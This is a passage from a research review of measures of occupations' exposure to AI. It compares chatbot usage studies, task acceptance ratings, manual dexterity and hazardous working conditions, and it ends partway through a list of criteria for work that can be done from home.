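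Steele and Cruz compared ChatGPT's work messages with Claude queries from August 2025. Thinking creatively, working with computers and documenting information rank high on both services. ChatGPT users also rely on it heavily for making decisions and for getting and interpreting information, while Claude users do more advising and teaching. Claude use is very uneven, with no queries for about 85% of O*NET's tasks. The median occupation accounts for less than 0.01% of queries, while the highest accounts for 14%.

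The two services may differ less than these rankings suggest. The Claude data include private use, and about half of the queries came through the programming interface that businesses use to build Claude into their software. Claude did the task largely by itself in about 70% of those queries, compared with 40% in ordinary chat. Anthropic also matched queries to tasks, which Steele and Cruz then grouped into activities, whereas the ChatGPT researchers matched messages directly to activities.

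Data from employers' own subscriptions mostly avoid the problem of private use. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's office software, and finds that the most common activities are much the same as in ChatGPT's work messages.

| Service | Kind of use | Leading activities |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | All messages | Getting, interpreting and documenting information |
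| ChatGPT, 2025 | Work messages | Documenting information, making decisions, thinking creatively, working with computers, interpreting information |
| Claude, August 2025 | Work and private use | Thinking creatively, working with computers, documenting information, advising, teaching |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2026 | Work | Making decisions, communicating with colleagues, documenting information |

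The share of messages about a kind of work can understate how many workers use AI for it. In *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), more than half of the active users of ChatGPT's business version use it for documentation or technical writing in a given week, and nearly half use it for technical digital work. Several other kinds of work have many users but make up a small share of messages.

Deming and his colleagues linked ChatGPT messages to users' occupations and found that making decisions and solving problems ranked first or second in every occupational group with enough data to rank two activities. It ranked first in sales, and educators used ChatGPT most for documenting information, so selling and teaching were not the main uses even in those occupations. An occupation's exposure may therefore depend less on its most characteristic activity than on how much information handling surrounds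 that activity. However, these workers chose to use ChatGPT, and they may do more desk work than their colleagues.

Occupations share many activities, which also makes it hard to attribute AI use to any one occupation. A request to summarise a report, for example, could come from someone in almost any job. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* therefore puts activities common to many jobs in a separate "generic" category.

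### What the user wants and what the AI does

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) separately classifies what a chatbot user is trying to get done and what the AI does to help. If someone asks which printer to buy, for example, the user's goal is to purchase goods, and the AI's action is to give a customer information. The main sample is about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free consumer chatbot, from January to September 2024. A second sample of the same size contains conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down.

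GPT-4o matched each conversation to all of the 332 intermediate activities that applied, averaging about three for the user's goal and six for the AI's action. In 40% of conversations, the goal and the action had no activities in common. Purchasing goods or services was 118 times as common among goals as among actions, and researching healthcare issues was 20 times as common. But giving information to customers was 8.6 times as common among actions as among goals.

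Copilot users mostly wanted to learn something or to communicate, and the AI mostly explained things and passed on information. Tomlinson and colleagues estimated that getting information, updating and using knowledge, interpreting information for others and communicating with people outside the organisation each made up a larger share of activity in Copilot conversations than in the US workforce. These comparisons are rough because human annotators agreed only moderately about which activities a conversation involved (a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.51), and GPT-4o's labels matched theirs somewhat less closely (0.40).

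The apparent exposure of a physical job can depend heavily on whether the score uses goals or actions. Fast-food cooks are at the 83rd percentile of occupations when the score uses goals and at the 6th when it uses actions. Butchers are at the 83rd and the 11th. Actuaries rise from the 42nd to the 76th. Part of the gap arises because Tomlinson and colleagues remove physical tasks from the weights on the action side. The cooks' high score on the goal side probably comes from people asking for recipes at home, which is weak evidence about fast-food kitchens.

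People mainly use Microsoft 365 Copilot to help them make decisions, communicate with colleagues and document work, while Copilot itself more often interprets information and gives advice. Its high use for decisions may therefore mostly augment workers' decision-making rather than automate it.

### From activities to occupations

Tomlinson and colleagues combine their results into an "AI applicability score" for each occupation, which is the Copilot score that BLS uses in its exposure categories. They calculate it once for goals and once for actions, and average the two:

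score = Σ [share of conversations ≥ 0.05%] × completion × scope × weight

As in observed exposure, the bracket means that activities below a threshold of frequency in the conversations add nothing. Completion is the share of conversations in which the AI finished the user's task, as judged by a language model. Scope is the share in which the AI could help with, or do, at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight is the activity's importance in the job. For example, an activity that passes the threshold and makes up a fifth of a job, with a completion rate of 0.9 and a scope of 0.5, adds 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09 to the job's score. Of the 332 activities, 127 pass the threshold as goals and 87 as actions.

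Interpreters and translators (0.49), historians (0.46), and writers and authors (0.45) have the highest scores. Occupations that involve analysis and advice also score high, with 0.36 for data scientists and 0.35 for management analysts. Roofers and housekeeping cleaners score about 0.01. Programmers of computer-controlled machine tools work in manufacturing but score 0.42 because they produce code.

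Some modestly paid occupations also involve a lot of information work. Customer service representatives, who number almost 2.9 million in the United States, score 0.41. Weighted by employment, the correlation between the score and wages across occupations is only 0.13. Without the weights, it rises to 0.17 for goals and 0.32 for actions, because weighting gives more influence to large, modestly paid sales and office occupations that handle a lot of information.

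These results mostly confirm the 2023 predictions. The Copilot score has an employment-weighted correlation of 0.73 with the share of tasks that Eloundou and colleagues' human raters put in class E1. The two measures differ mainly in information work, where the raters underestimated AI's relevance to occupations such as proofreaders and software developers.

Law and management fit the pattern less well. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, find that legal occupations average 1.39 standard deviations above the mean on AIOE and managers 1.01. In the Copilot data, both job families score only 0.13, below food preparation and serving at 0.17. This ranking is questionable because an activity counts only if it makes up at least 0.05% of conversations on a consumer service. Cooking questions easily meet that threshold, but specialised legal work may not, because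 few of the users are lawyers.

The scores also rose during the nine months of data. The number of goals needed to cover 75% of use grew from 20 to 28, so more activities crossed the threshold. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the wider range of goals mainly to new kinds of users, because individual users narrowed what they asked for over the same period. An attribute's association with this score can therefore change as different people start using a chatbot, even if the AI stays the same.

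### Whether AI can attempt a task, and how well it does it

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, separate two questions that most exposure scores combine: whether a language model can help with a task, and whether people who know the job would accept its work. They had GPT-4 judge which of 18,786 O*NET tasks a language model could shorten by at least 10%. This threshold is much lower than the 50% Eloundou and colleagues used, and 62.6% of the tasks met it.

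GPT-5 then wrote short, concrete examples of these tasks, with all the necessary information in the text. Mertens and colleagues collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and recruited people with at least six months' experience in the occupation to rate them. The raters didn't know that AI had written the answers. They rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or higher means that a manager would accept it without edits. The results cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, and 60% of the ratings were 7 or higher.

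Acceptance rates range only from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, while the share of tasks that pass the first screen varies about fivefold between job families, as Sartor and colleagues point out. They multiply the two figures to estimate the share of all tasks in a family that a language model completes acceptably, which is 52% in computer and mathematical occupations and 12% in construction and extraction. Dividing these estimates by the families' acceptance rates, 55.6% and 68.4%, shows that about 94% of computing tasks pass the screen, against about 18% of construction tasks. If the acceptance rates had been equal, the estimated share for computing would have been 5.3 times that for construction, instead of 4.3 times.

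The Copilot data have a similar structure. In the table below, coverage is the importance-weighted share of a family's work made up of activities common enough in those data to pass Tomlinson and colleagues' threshold.

| Job family | Answers accepted (Mertens and colleagues) | Copilot coverage | Copilot completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 64% | 86% |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 56% | 89% |
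| Legal | 49.8% | 33% | 89% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 25% | 91% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 22% | 92% |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 16% | 92% |

Across all 22 job families, coverage ranges from 11% to 64%, but completion ranges only from 80% to 94%. The family averages for the two measures have a correlation of about −0.7, so Copilot tends to complete slightly more of what people ask in families where it covers less of the work.

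An attribute such as documenting information therefore mostly indicates whether a task can be done through text. It is a much weaker indicator of how well AI does the task, and if anything, acceptance is somewhat lower in the occupational families with the most information work. A language model can attempt both a mechanic's repair report and an accountant's budget report because both are text. The accountant's job has higher exposure because far more of it consists of such tasks.

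Acceptance is lower in information-heavy families partly because their tasks take longer. In Mertens and colleagues' data, a task that takes ten times as long has an acceptance rate about 6.6 percentage points lower. The average computing task takes 20.2 hours and the average repair task 5.1, so length accounts for roughly 4 of the 13 points between those families' acceptance rates. The rest may come from selection, since the few repair tasks that pass the screen are probably the easiest to put into words. Raters in different fields may also have different standards.

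Law is the clearest example of a field where AI can attempt far more tasks than it does well. About 85% of legal tasks pass the screen, but because the acceptance rate is low, a model completes only 42% of legal tasks acceptably. Legal work ranks second among the 22 families on AIOE but tenth by this share. The acceptance rate for law is less precise than most because it is based on 600 ratings, compared with 5,755 for computing.

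The design of both studies limits how far this reasoning goes. Mertens and colleagues included only examples that a model could complete in text without outside information, and left out work that involves opening files, using other software or going back and forth with people. That probably makes acceptance more uniform than it would be on the job. Copilot's users chose what to ask, and probably didn't ask for things they knew it couldn't do. The first screen also relies on GPT-4's judgement rather than observation. High acceptance in construction is therefore evidence only about the small part of the work that someone can write down in full.

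The acceptance rates are also averages that include older models. On tasks of an hour and a half, the acceptance rate for the best models in the study rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to more than 70% by autumn 2025, and newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families. If that continues, acceptance rates will approach their maximum in nearly every job family, and differences in exposure will depend even more on which tasks AI can attempt. AI agents that open files and operate software can already attempt some of the tasks that Mertens and colleagues had to leave out, and many of those tasks are in desk jobs that already have high exposure.

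## Manual dexterity and handling objects

Jobs that need more dexterity, handling of objects or physical effort tend to have lower AIOE, LLM exposure and observed exposure. This negative relationship is well established, but researchers seldom publish a coefficient for dexterity alone. Most available figures are for broader measures of physical work or for closely related skills.

*Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* gives the broadest summary. It condenses 232 O*NET ratings into a first principal component, the weighted sum of the ratings that captures as much as possible of the variation between occupations (32.6%). Written comprehension, email and computer work raise an occupation's score, while manual dexterity, strength, flexibility and repairing lower it. The table reverses the sign, so a higher score there means more manual work.

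*The AI Skills Shift* (2026) has the closest figures for use of Claude. It correlates the importance of O*NET's skills with exposure across 744 occupations. Those skills include operating equipment and troubleshooting, but not dexterity, which O*NET classes as an ability.

| Exposure measure | O*NET attribute | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AIOE | Summary score for manual work | −0.91 (rank) |
| LLM exposure, ratings by four models combined | Summary score for manual work | −0.84 (rank) |
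| Webb's patent score | Summary score for manual work | 0.07 (rank) |
| Claude use | Operation and control of equipment | −0.46 |
| Claude use | Troubleshooting | −0.40 |
| Claude use | Programming | 0.46 |

The first two correlations are probably stronger than a correlation for dexterity alone would be, because the summary score also reflects how little reading, writing and computing a job involves. A second analysis in the same paper selected 83 of the 232 O*NET ratings as the best predictors of a combined exposure score. Finger dexterity was one of them, so it may add some information that the other ratings don't. However, such selection can be fairly arbitrary when many of the ratings are correlated.

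For general physical activity, Yu provides indirect evidence. He built a physical-demand score from O*NET's ratings of climbing, kneeling, bending and standing, and added it to a regression of poor working conditions on LLM exposure. The coefficient on LLM exposure shrank from −0.343 to −0.093. In a linear regression, the two coefficients have an exact relationship:

coefficient without physical demands = coefficient with them + γ·δ

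Here γ is the coefficient of physical demands on poor conditions, with exposure held fixed, and δ is the coefficient from a regression of physical demands on exposure. The product γ·δ must therefore be −0.25. Physically demanding jobs usually have worse conditions, so γ is positive and δ must be negative. With an illustrative γ of 0.6, δ would be about −0.42. This relationship holds within job families, such as among construction jobs. Exposure also differs widely between families. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, report an average LLM exposure of 0.069 for construction and extraction and 0.741 for computer and mathematical work.

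These signs are unsurprising given what the measures cover. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023) lists all ten applications behind AIOE, and none involves moving an object. Physical tasks score zero on the other two measures.

### Splitting jobs into small actions

Manual jobs include work that involves no handling of objects, which an occupation's average exposure score doesn't show separately. A plumber called to a burst pipe also writes down the address, calms the customer, takes payment and files a record. *The atomic structure of work* (Gao and Huang, 2026) separates these parts by splitting O*NET's detailed work activities into small actions like these.

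Four language models each drafted a sequence of steps for every activity, then wrote a combined version after reading the others' drafts. The models voted on the best version, and three stronger models decided close votes. Gao and Huang dropped 126 of the 2,087 activities because the models didn't reach agreement or a vote failed. The remaining 1,961 activities contained 15,817 small actions, about eight per activity. Software then grouped the actions into seven classes by the similarity of their descriptions, including physical work with tools, diagnosis, service to people, and planning and design. About 36% of the actions, such as reviewing or following up, were too general for any class. The grouping used no exposure scores, so it doesn't by itself make physical work look less exposed.

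Gao and Huang then compared the classes on their own automation index, which runs from 0 to 1. The index combines language models' ratings of what AI can technically do with ratings of the business risk of letting AI do it. High risk rules out automation regardless of capability. The index scores whole activities, so each activity is normally assigned to the class with the largest share of its actions.

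The 170 activities that consist mainly of physical work with tools have an average score of 0.054, the lowest of the eight groups. The 99 planning and design activities have the highest average, at 0.499. The averages of the other six groups are all within about 0.11 of one another. Cliff's delta between the highest and lowest groups is 0.80. This is the probability that a randomly chosen planning and design activity scores higher than a randomly chosen physical activity, minus the probability that it scores lower.

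Some gap between the highest and lowest group averages would arise by chance, so Gao and Huang randomly reassigned the activities to eight groups of the same sizes 20,000 times. The gap was 0.074 in a typical random grouping and never reached the actual 0.445. They found much weaker evidence of a pattern among the six middle groups, whose averages were about as close together as chance would produce, so work doesn't divide neatly into exposed and unexposed halves.

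The result also holds when GPT-4's task ratings from Eloundou and colleagues replace Gao and Huang's index, with a Cliff's delta of 0.90 between the two extremes. Across individual activities, the ratings and the index have a rank correlation of 0.635.

To explain the gap, Gao and Huang sorted the actions by what they mainly require: language, perception, bodily action, or a human for social or institutional reasons. In planning and design, 95% of the actions mainly require language. In physical work with tools, only 15% do, while 56% mainly require bodily action. Activities that consist mostly of language have an average index of 0.427, compared with 0.219 for those that mostly need a human, 0.125 for perception and 0.060 for bodily action.

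Three people who didn't know the study's hypotheses sorted 150 of the actions into the same four types. They agreed very well with one another (a kappa of 0.90) but less well with the automatic labels (0.63). The software assigned too few actions to language and too many to perception and to work that needs a human. Gao and Huang therefore trust the labels for whole classes more than for single actions. The three people also rated the breakdowns of 79 activities highly for completeness and accuracy, though they noticed some filler steps and some steps that went beyond the activity. For example, the steps for "plan" or "assess" sometimes included carrying out the plan.

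This audit supports the types and the breakdowns, but the people who took part in it didn't rate exposure. Both scores that apply to individual activities come from language models, which may share errors about physical work. AIOE and Frey and Osborne's score don't come from language models, but they exist only for whole occupations, so Gao and Huang had to give every activity in an occupation the same value. The actions are also scripts written by models rather than observations of people at work, and scripts tend to leave out constant vigilance and the small adjustments that skilled workers make without thinking. A further problem for studying dexterity is that a low score on the index can reflect high risk as well as limited capability. Some of the 0.054 may therefore come from the danger of a mistake with a power tool.

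### The reversal since 2013

Physical work with tools had the highest exposure of any class on Frey and Osborne's 2013 score. The table gives the averages for six of the nine groups that Gao and Huang used to compare periods. For this comparison, they split the diagnosis class into three, which slightly changes the averages of the other classes.

| Type of work | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | AIOE | GPT-4 ratings, 2023 | Gao and Huang's index, 2026 |
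|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work with tools | 0.703 | −0.787 | 0.086 | 0.058 |
| Monitoring equipment | 0.654 | −0.601 | 0.214 | 0.035 |
| Patrolling | 0.388 | 0.112 | 0.357 | 0.132 |
| Service to people | 0.300 | 0.357 | 0.380 | 0.262 |
| Data analysis | 0.340 | 0.890 | 0.543 | 0.601 |
| Planning and design | 0.287 | 0.469 | 0.497 | 0.504 |

Many manual jobs required little creative or social skill, which helps explain the 0.703 even though Frey and Osborne counted dexterity as an obstacle to automation. In *The Future of Employment*, they argued that robots couldn't yet handle irregular objects reliably or recover after dropping one, but their model also counted creative and social skill as obstacles. They considered a dishwasher's job easier to automate than a public relations specialist's because it needs so little social intelligence.

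A simplified version of the model shows how this works. Suppose that the probability of automation is 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), with:

f = 3 − 0.03·D − 0.04·S − 0.04·C

D, S and C are the levels of dexterity, social skill and creativity the job needs, from 0 to 100. The weights and ratings are illustrative.

| Job | D | S | C | f | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 40 | 15 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
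| Dishwasher, if the job needed no dexterity | 0 | 15 | 5 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Public relations specialist | 10 | 75 | 60 | −2.7 | 0.06 |

Dexterity lowers the dishwasher's probability from 0.90 to 0.73, so it acts as an obstacle. But the dishwasher still scores far above the public relations specialist, and across many such jobs dexterity would correlate positively with the score. Frey and Osborne's actual model was non-linear, so a variable could matter more in some jobs than in others. It reproduced their own classification of occupations better than a linear version did.

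Another reason many manual jobs scored low on this obstacle is that Frey and Osborne used O*NET's level ratings. On that scale, screwing in a light bulb is an example of low manual dexterity, packing oranges quickly is medium, and open-heart surgery is high. Dexterity is important to a dishwasher's job because dishwashers use their hands all day, but they don't need a surgeon's level of it.

Gao and Huang found further evidence of the reversal when they compared the 2013 score with the share of each occupation's actions that mainly involve language. Across 618 occupations, the rank correlation is −0.40, so the jobs that seemed easiest to automate in 2013 tended to involve less language. The relationship is moderate, and language content accounts for about 16% of the variation in the 2013 ranking.

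The 2013 score and Gao and Huang's index are almost unrelated across occupations, with a correlation of only −0.08. The extremes changed places, as one might expect given that language models mainly do language work, but the ranking as a whole did not reverse. One likely reason is office work, which Frey and Osborne also considered highly automatable and which has high exposure on the newer measures too.

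Part of the reversal comes from scope, since Frey and Osborne's score includes robots and most newer scores don't. Gao and Huang accept this objection but argue that each choice of scope reflected what engineers of the time expected machines to do. They also point out that AIOE, which predates ChatGPT and uses no ratings by language models, already ranks physical work lowest. This is useful support, but the problem of scope remains because AIOE doesn't cover robots either.

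Changes in the jobs themselves explain little of the reversal. Gao and Huang repeated the comparison using the links between occupations and activities from O*NET's March 2014 release, and the two extremes still swapped places.

### Finger dexterity as a sign of routine work

Ten years before Frey and Osborne's paper, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) used finger dexterity to identify work that machines could take over. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, they studied how computers changed American jobs between 1960 and 1998. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line was routine in this sense, but driving through city traffic was not, because nobody could write down all the rules.

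Their data came from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, O*NET's predecessor, which had no rating for routine manual work. They used finger dexterity as the closest substitute, and the coordination of eyes, hands and feet to measure non-routine manual work. Each score is a percentile in the 1960 distribution of jobs, so the average worker in 1960 scored 50.

Between 1970 and 1998, the average for finger dexterity fell by 4.3 points as employment moved to other occupations. The measure of routine mental work fell by 8.7 points. Both had risen during the 1960s, so the timing fits the spread of computers. But coordination of eyes, hands and feet declined in every decade, and fastest in the 1960s. Computers can't easily explain that, so at least some of the shift away from manual work must have had other causes.

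Cavounidis, Dicandia and colleagues interpret the history differently in *The Nature of Technological Change 1960-2016*. They infer from workers' moves between jobs that the productivity of finger dexterity grew rapidly over those decades, while the productivity of abstract and social skills grew slowly. On this account, technology made dexterous workers more productive. Employers may still have needed fewer of them if demand for the product grew more slowly than each worker's output. A fall in the use of a skill therefore doesn't prove that machines replaced it directly.

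Finger dexterity can lead to opposite predictions about automation because its rating describes what a worker's hands must do but not how predictable the work is. An electronics assembler and a surgeon both need skilled fingers, but the assembler repeats nearly the same movement on identical parts, which suits a programmed machine, while the surgeon works on bodies that all differ. Autor and colleagues chose the measure with jobs like the assembler's in mind, whereas Frey and Osborne were thinking of how difficult it is to handle irregular objects. Language-model scores treat the two kinds of handling alike, because a chatbot can do neither. The relationship between finger dexterity and exposure becomes positive on scores that cover robots, since Sartor and colleagues relate finger dexterity to what robots can do.

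Employers can also make the work more predictable. Autor and colleagues note that a controlled environment can make up for a machine's lack of flexibility. Frey and Osborne give the example of Kiva Systems, which put barcode stickers on warehouse floors to guide its robots. Building parts of houses in factories has a similar effect, because robots can then work indoors on standard pieces instead of on an uneven site in changing weather. Such changes may make a job much easier to automate without reducing the dexterity a human would need to do it.

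### The workers with zero observed exposure

The 30% of American workers with zero observed exposure include cooks, bartenders, dishwashers, lifeguards, motorcycle mechanics and dressing room attendants. Anthropic reports that 4.5% of this group have a graduate degree, compared with 17.4% of the most exposed quarter of workers. It also reports that the most exposed quarter earn 47% more on average.

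Dexterity plausibly explains the low exposure of mechanics and dishwashers, who spend most of their time handling things. It explains lifeguards' low exposure less well, because although they need strength and swimming ability for a rescue, they spend most of a shift watching the water. The nearest class in Gao and Huang's data is probably patrolling, with an index of 0.132. Monitoring equipment, which is also mostly watching, scores even lower than physical work with tools. A job can therefore have very low exposure without much skilled handling, if someone has to be there to see what happens and respond.

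Heavy use of the fingers does not guarantee low exposure either. Data entry keyers type all day, yet their observed exposure is 67%, among the ten highest. They use their fingers only to get information into a computer, which software can do without a keyboard. Bartenders have to use their hands to change physical things, such as by filling a glass. Whether a worker's hands enter information or change physical things predicts exposure to language models better than how much the fingers move.

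Bartenders also take orders, check customers' ages, plan menus and order stock. A language model could help with menus and stock lists, so the score of exactly zero results from both the physical side of the job and the threshold of 100 work-related uses. Use can also be low in non-manual jobs. Anthropic finds that Claude covers only 33% of the tasks in computer and mathematical work, although 94% are feasible, and it has seen no use of Claude to authorise drug refills, which is also feasible.

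Tomlinson and colleagues' Copilot scores, which use a different threshold and data from a consumer service, vary among some of these occupations. For each occupation, the table gives the average score of the wider group it belongs to.

| Occupation with zero observed exposure | Wider group in the Copilot data | Group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Dressing room attendants | Entertainment attendants | 0.27 |
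| Bartenders | Food and beverage serving | 0.20 |
| Cooks | Cooks and food preparation | 0.15 |
| Lifeguards | Other protective service | 0.14 |
| Dishwashers | Other food preparation and serving | 0.12 |
| Motorcycle mechanics | Vehicle and mobile equipment mechanics | 0.10 |

For comparison, lawyers and judges average 0.17 and construction trades 0.07. The ranking roughly fits the idea that customer contact raises the score and hands-on repair lowers it. However, the groups are broad, and home cooks and other private users may have raised the scores for food work. Tomlinson and colleagues also find that in physical occupations such as food preparation, AI is more likely to assist with the work than to do it. Observed exposure gives assistance only half weight, so these jobs would probably still score low even if more of their tasks passed the threshold.

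*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how feasible it would be to train AI on an occupation's tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and learns from a score for each attempt. Data entry keyers rank highest, with 76 points out of 100. Dishwashers, bartender helpers and housekeeping cleaners are among 47 occupations that score zero. Because this index doesn't depend on how often people use chatbots, low chatbot use can't be the only reason for their low exposure. Histology technicians, who prepare tissue samples for the microscope, also score zero. Their work requires technical training and takes place in a laboratory, but they also have to handle physical material.

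## Hazardous and harsh working conditions

Many jobs that involve skilled handling are also dangerous, dirty or noisy, and these conditions are also associated with lower AI exposure. Yu, who provides the most detailed evidence, examined the common argument for automation that machines relieve people of dull, dirty and dangerous work, and found higher exposure in occupations where such conditions are rarer. But most of this association disappears in comparisons between jobs with similar physical demands, so hazards may be mainly a sign of physical work rather than an obstacle to AI.

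### The index of 21 conditions

Yu chose 21 of O*NET's work context items and sorted them into three groups.

| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Dangerous (8) | Radiation; disease or infection; high places; hazardous conditions; hazardous equipment; minor burns, cuts, bites or stings; common protective equipment; specialised protective equipment |
| Dirty (8) | Outdoors in all weather; outdoors under cover; noise; very hot or cold temperatures; very bright or inadequate lighting; contaminants; cramped spaces or awkward positions; whole-body vibration |
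| Dull (5) | Three items on repetition and machine pacing; two on freedom to decide, reversed so that a high score means little freedom |

Each item has a rating from 1 to 5. Yu standardised the items, averaged them within each group, standardised the three averages, and averaged those into a composite. Because the groups count equally, each of the five Dull items has more influence on the composite than each of the eight Dangerous items. Weighting all items equally instead makes little difference to the results, changing the main coefficient from −0.350 to −0.348.

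O*NET has usable ratings for 911 detailed occupations, which Yu combined into 786 broader ones. Of these, 781 had both an LLM exposure rating (from GPT-4) and an AIOE score. Loan interviewers were left out because O*NET recommends suppressing all their danger ratings, and another 26 occupations were left out because they had no usable employment figures. The remaining 754 occupations account for about 130 million jobs, or 92% of the national total in the employment survey.

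The main model compares occupations within the same job family:

conditions = job family's baseline + b × exposure + error

Here b is a standardised coefficient, which Yu estimated with equal weights and with employment weights. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Conditions | Weights | LLM exposure | AIOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Equal | −0.322 (−0.460 to −0.183) | −0.413 (−0.584 to −0.243) |
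| Dangerous | Employment | −0.187 (−0.313 to −0.061) | −0.300 (−0.439 to −0.161) |
| Dirty | Equal | −0.307 (−0.426 to −0.188) | −0.425 (−0.611 to −0.240) |
| Dirty | Employment | −0.202 (−0.305 to −0.100) | −0.334 (−0.508 to −0.159) |
| Composite | Equal | −0.350 (−0.470 to −0.229) | −0.528 (−0.715 to −0.341) |
| Composite | Employment | −0.285 (−0.362 to −0.208) | −0.425 (−0.517 to −0.332) |

All of these intervals lie below zero. No single job family accounts for the result, because the composite coefficient for LLM exposure stays between −0.369 and −0.320 when Yu leaves out each family in turn. The intervals are approximate because the method treats the 22 job families, rather than the 754 occupations, as the independent units.

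The coefficients for danger and dirt are closer to zero when occupations are weighted by employment. One plausible reason is that some very large occupations with low exposure aren't especially dangerous. Housekeeping cleaners, for example, score slightly below average on the Dangerous items (−0.11) and well below average on the Dirty ones (−0.78).

The equally weighted composite has a larger coefficient than any of its three parts, but only because it is rescaled, so the difference is not evidence that the conditions matter more in combination. The LLM coefficients for the three groups average −0.291. Because the three scores are imperfectly correlated, their average varies less than the scores themselves, with a standard deviation of about 0.83. Rescaling that standard deviation to 1 changes the coefficient from −0.291 to −0.350.

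Yu also tried a version of observed exposure, whose employment-weighted average is 0.205 in the quarter of occupations with the best conditions and 0.012 in the quarter with the worst. Within job families, the coefficient is −0.248 with equal weights and −0.110 with employment weights, though the interval for the latter just includes zero (−0.231 to 0.011).

### Holding physical demands fixed

The composite's association with LLM exposure shrinks in two large steps. The table shows the results with equal weights.

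| What the model holds fixed | Occupations | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 754 | −0.674 |
| Job family | 754 | −0.350 |
| Job family, in the smaller sample with complete data | 736 | −0.343 |
| Job family and physical demands | 736 | −0.093 |
| Job family, physical demands, preparation and pay | 736 | −0.095 (−0.214 to 0.023) |

Nearly half of the original association reflects differences between job families. Yu's score for physical demands, which combines ratings for climbing, kneeling, bending and standing, accounts for almost three quarters of what remains. Adding the median wage and the education, training and experience a job requires then changes almost nothing. Yu used the same 736 occupations for the last three steps, so the fall from −0.343 to −0.093 can't be due to a change of sample.

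The coefficient for AIOE starts at −0.793, shrinks to −0.528 within job families, and ends at −0.186 (−0.320 to −0.052) with everything held fixed. The final interval stays below zero, but the coefficient is nearly two thirds smaller than it was within families, a proportional drop not much smaller than that for LLM exposure. The final intervals for AIOE and LLM exposure overlap a good deal, and Yu did not test whether the coefficients differ. Shared data may be one reason for AIOE's remaining association, because O*NET's analysts consult work contexts when they rate the abilities that make up AIOE.

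With employment weights, the final coefficient is −0.147 for LLM exposure (−0.316 to 0.022) and −0.264 for AIOE (−0.468 to −0.060). The weighted LLM estimate is larger than the unweighted one, but its wide interval includes both zero and an association nearly as strong as the unadjusted estimate.

Yu also reports a partial R², the share of the variation left unexplained by the other variables that exposure explains. If job family, physical demands, preparation and pay left 200 units of variation in conditions unexplained, and adding exposure reduced this to 197.8, the partial R² would be 2.2 / 200, or 1.1%. This is Yu's figure for LLM exposure with equal weights. The square root of the partial R², with the sign of exposure's coefficient, is the partial correlation, which is the correlation between exposure and conditions after removing what the other variables explain of each.

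| Measure and weights | Partial R² | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LLM exposure, equal | 1.1% | −0.10 |
| LLM exposure, employment | 3.4% | −0.18 |
| AIOE, equal | 2.4% | −0.15 |
| AIOE, employment | 7.6% | −0.28 |

If a job's physical demands, required preparation and pay are already known, its exposure score does little to help predict its working conditions. This doesn't prove that physical demands cause the original association, because adjusting for them may also remove some of the variation in the hazards themselves. Working in high places usually involves climbing, for example, and working in a cramped space usually involves kneeling or bending. Yu published the adjusted models only for the composite, so the coefficient for danger alone might shrink by more or less than the composite's.

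### Why hazards go with low exposure

Hazardous conditions can be correlated with low exposure without affecting it. Suppose exposure is 0.60 in all desk jobs and 0.10 in all physical jobs, however dangerous they are.

| | Few hazards | Many hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Desk jobs (exposure 0.60) | 40 | 10 |
| Physical jobs (exposure 0.10) | 10 | 40 |

Occupations with few hazards have an average AI exposure of 0.50, and those with many hazards average 0.20. The correlation between hazards and AI exposure is −0.6. The difference is zero among desk jobs alone and among physical jobs alone. Yu's results are similar, except that some of the association remains within these groups.

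The scoring rules suggest the same explanation, because they don't include danger as a criterion for LLM exposure. Mouchel and colleagues note that a task that sounds suitable for AI may not be if it depends on physical access, real-time interaction, exact execution or responsibility for serious outcomes. Their list doesn't include danger to the worker, and none of the six job ratings in their prompt measures it, though one covers responsibility for other people's health and safety. A chatbot can draft a roofer's estimate as easily as a decorator's, although the roofer's job is more dangerous. Yu makes a similar point about drivers. Software that helps with dispatch might change how they plan their work but leave the hazards of driving unchanged.

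Hazards could still matter indirectly, because an employer may insist that a person do or check any work where an error could injure someone. Some measures account for this by using work contexts to lower exposure scores, but LLM exposure and AIOE don't.

Harsh conditions also tend to occur together. Yu's Dirty and Dangerous scores have a correlation of 0.804, so they share about 65% of their variation, and their separate coefficients largely repeat one finding. The labels are also imprecise. Across 170 occupations, fatal injuries per job have a rank correlation of 0.684 with the Dirty score but only 0.555 with the Dangerous score. This comparison is rough because it divides 2024 deaths by 2021 employment. Still, it makes sense that outdoor work and vibration, which are in the Dirty score, would be at least as closely related to fatal accidents as infection and radiation, which are in the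 Dangerous score. Infection and radiation mostly cause illness, which a count of fatal injuries would largely miss.

Much of what these conditions have in common is that the worker has to be on site. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used O*NET to classify which occupations people could do entirely from home. They ruled an occupation out if it met any one of 15 conditions, several of which are hazards:

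- Most respondents work outdoors every day.
- The average respondent faces disease or infection at least once a week.
- The average respondent risks minor burns, cuts, bites or stings at least once a week.
- The average respondent wears protective equipment most of the time.

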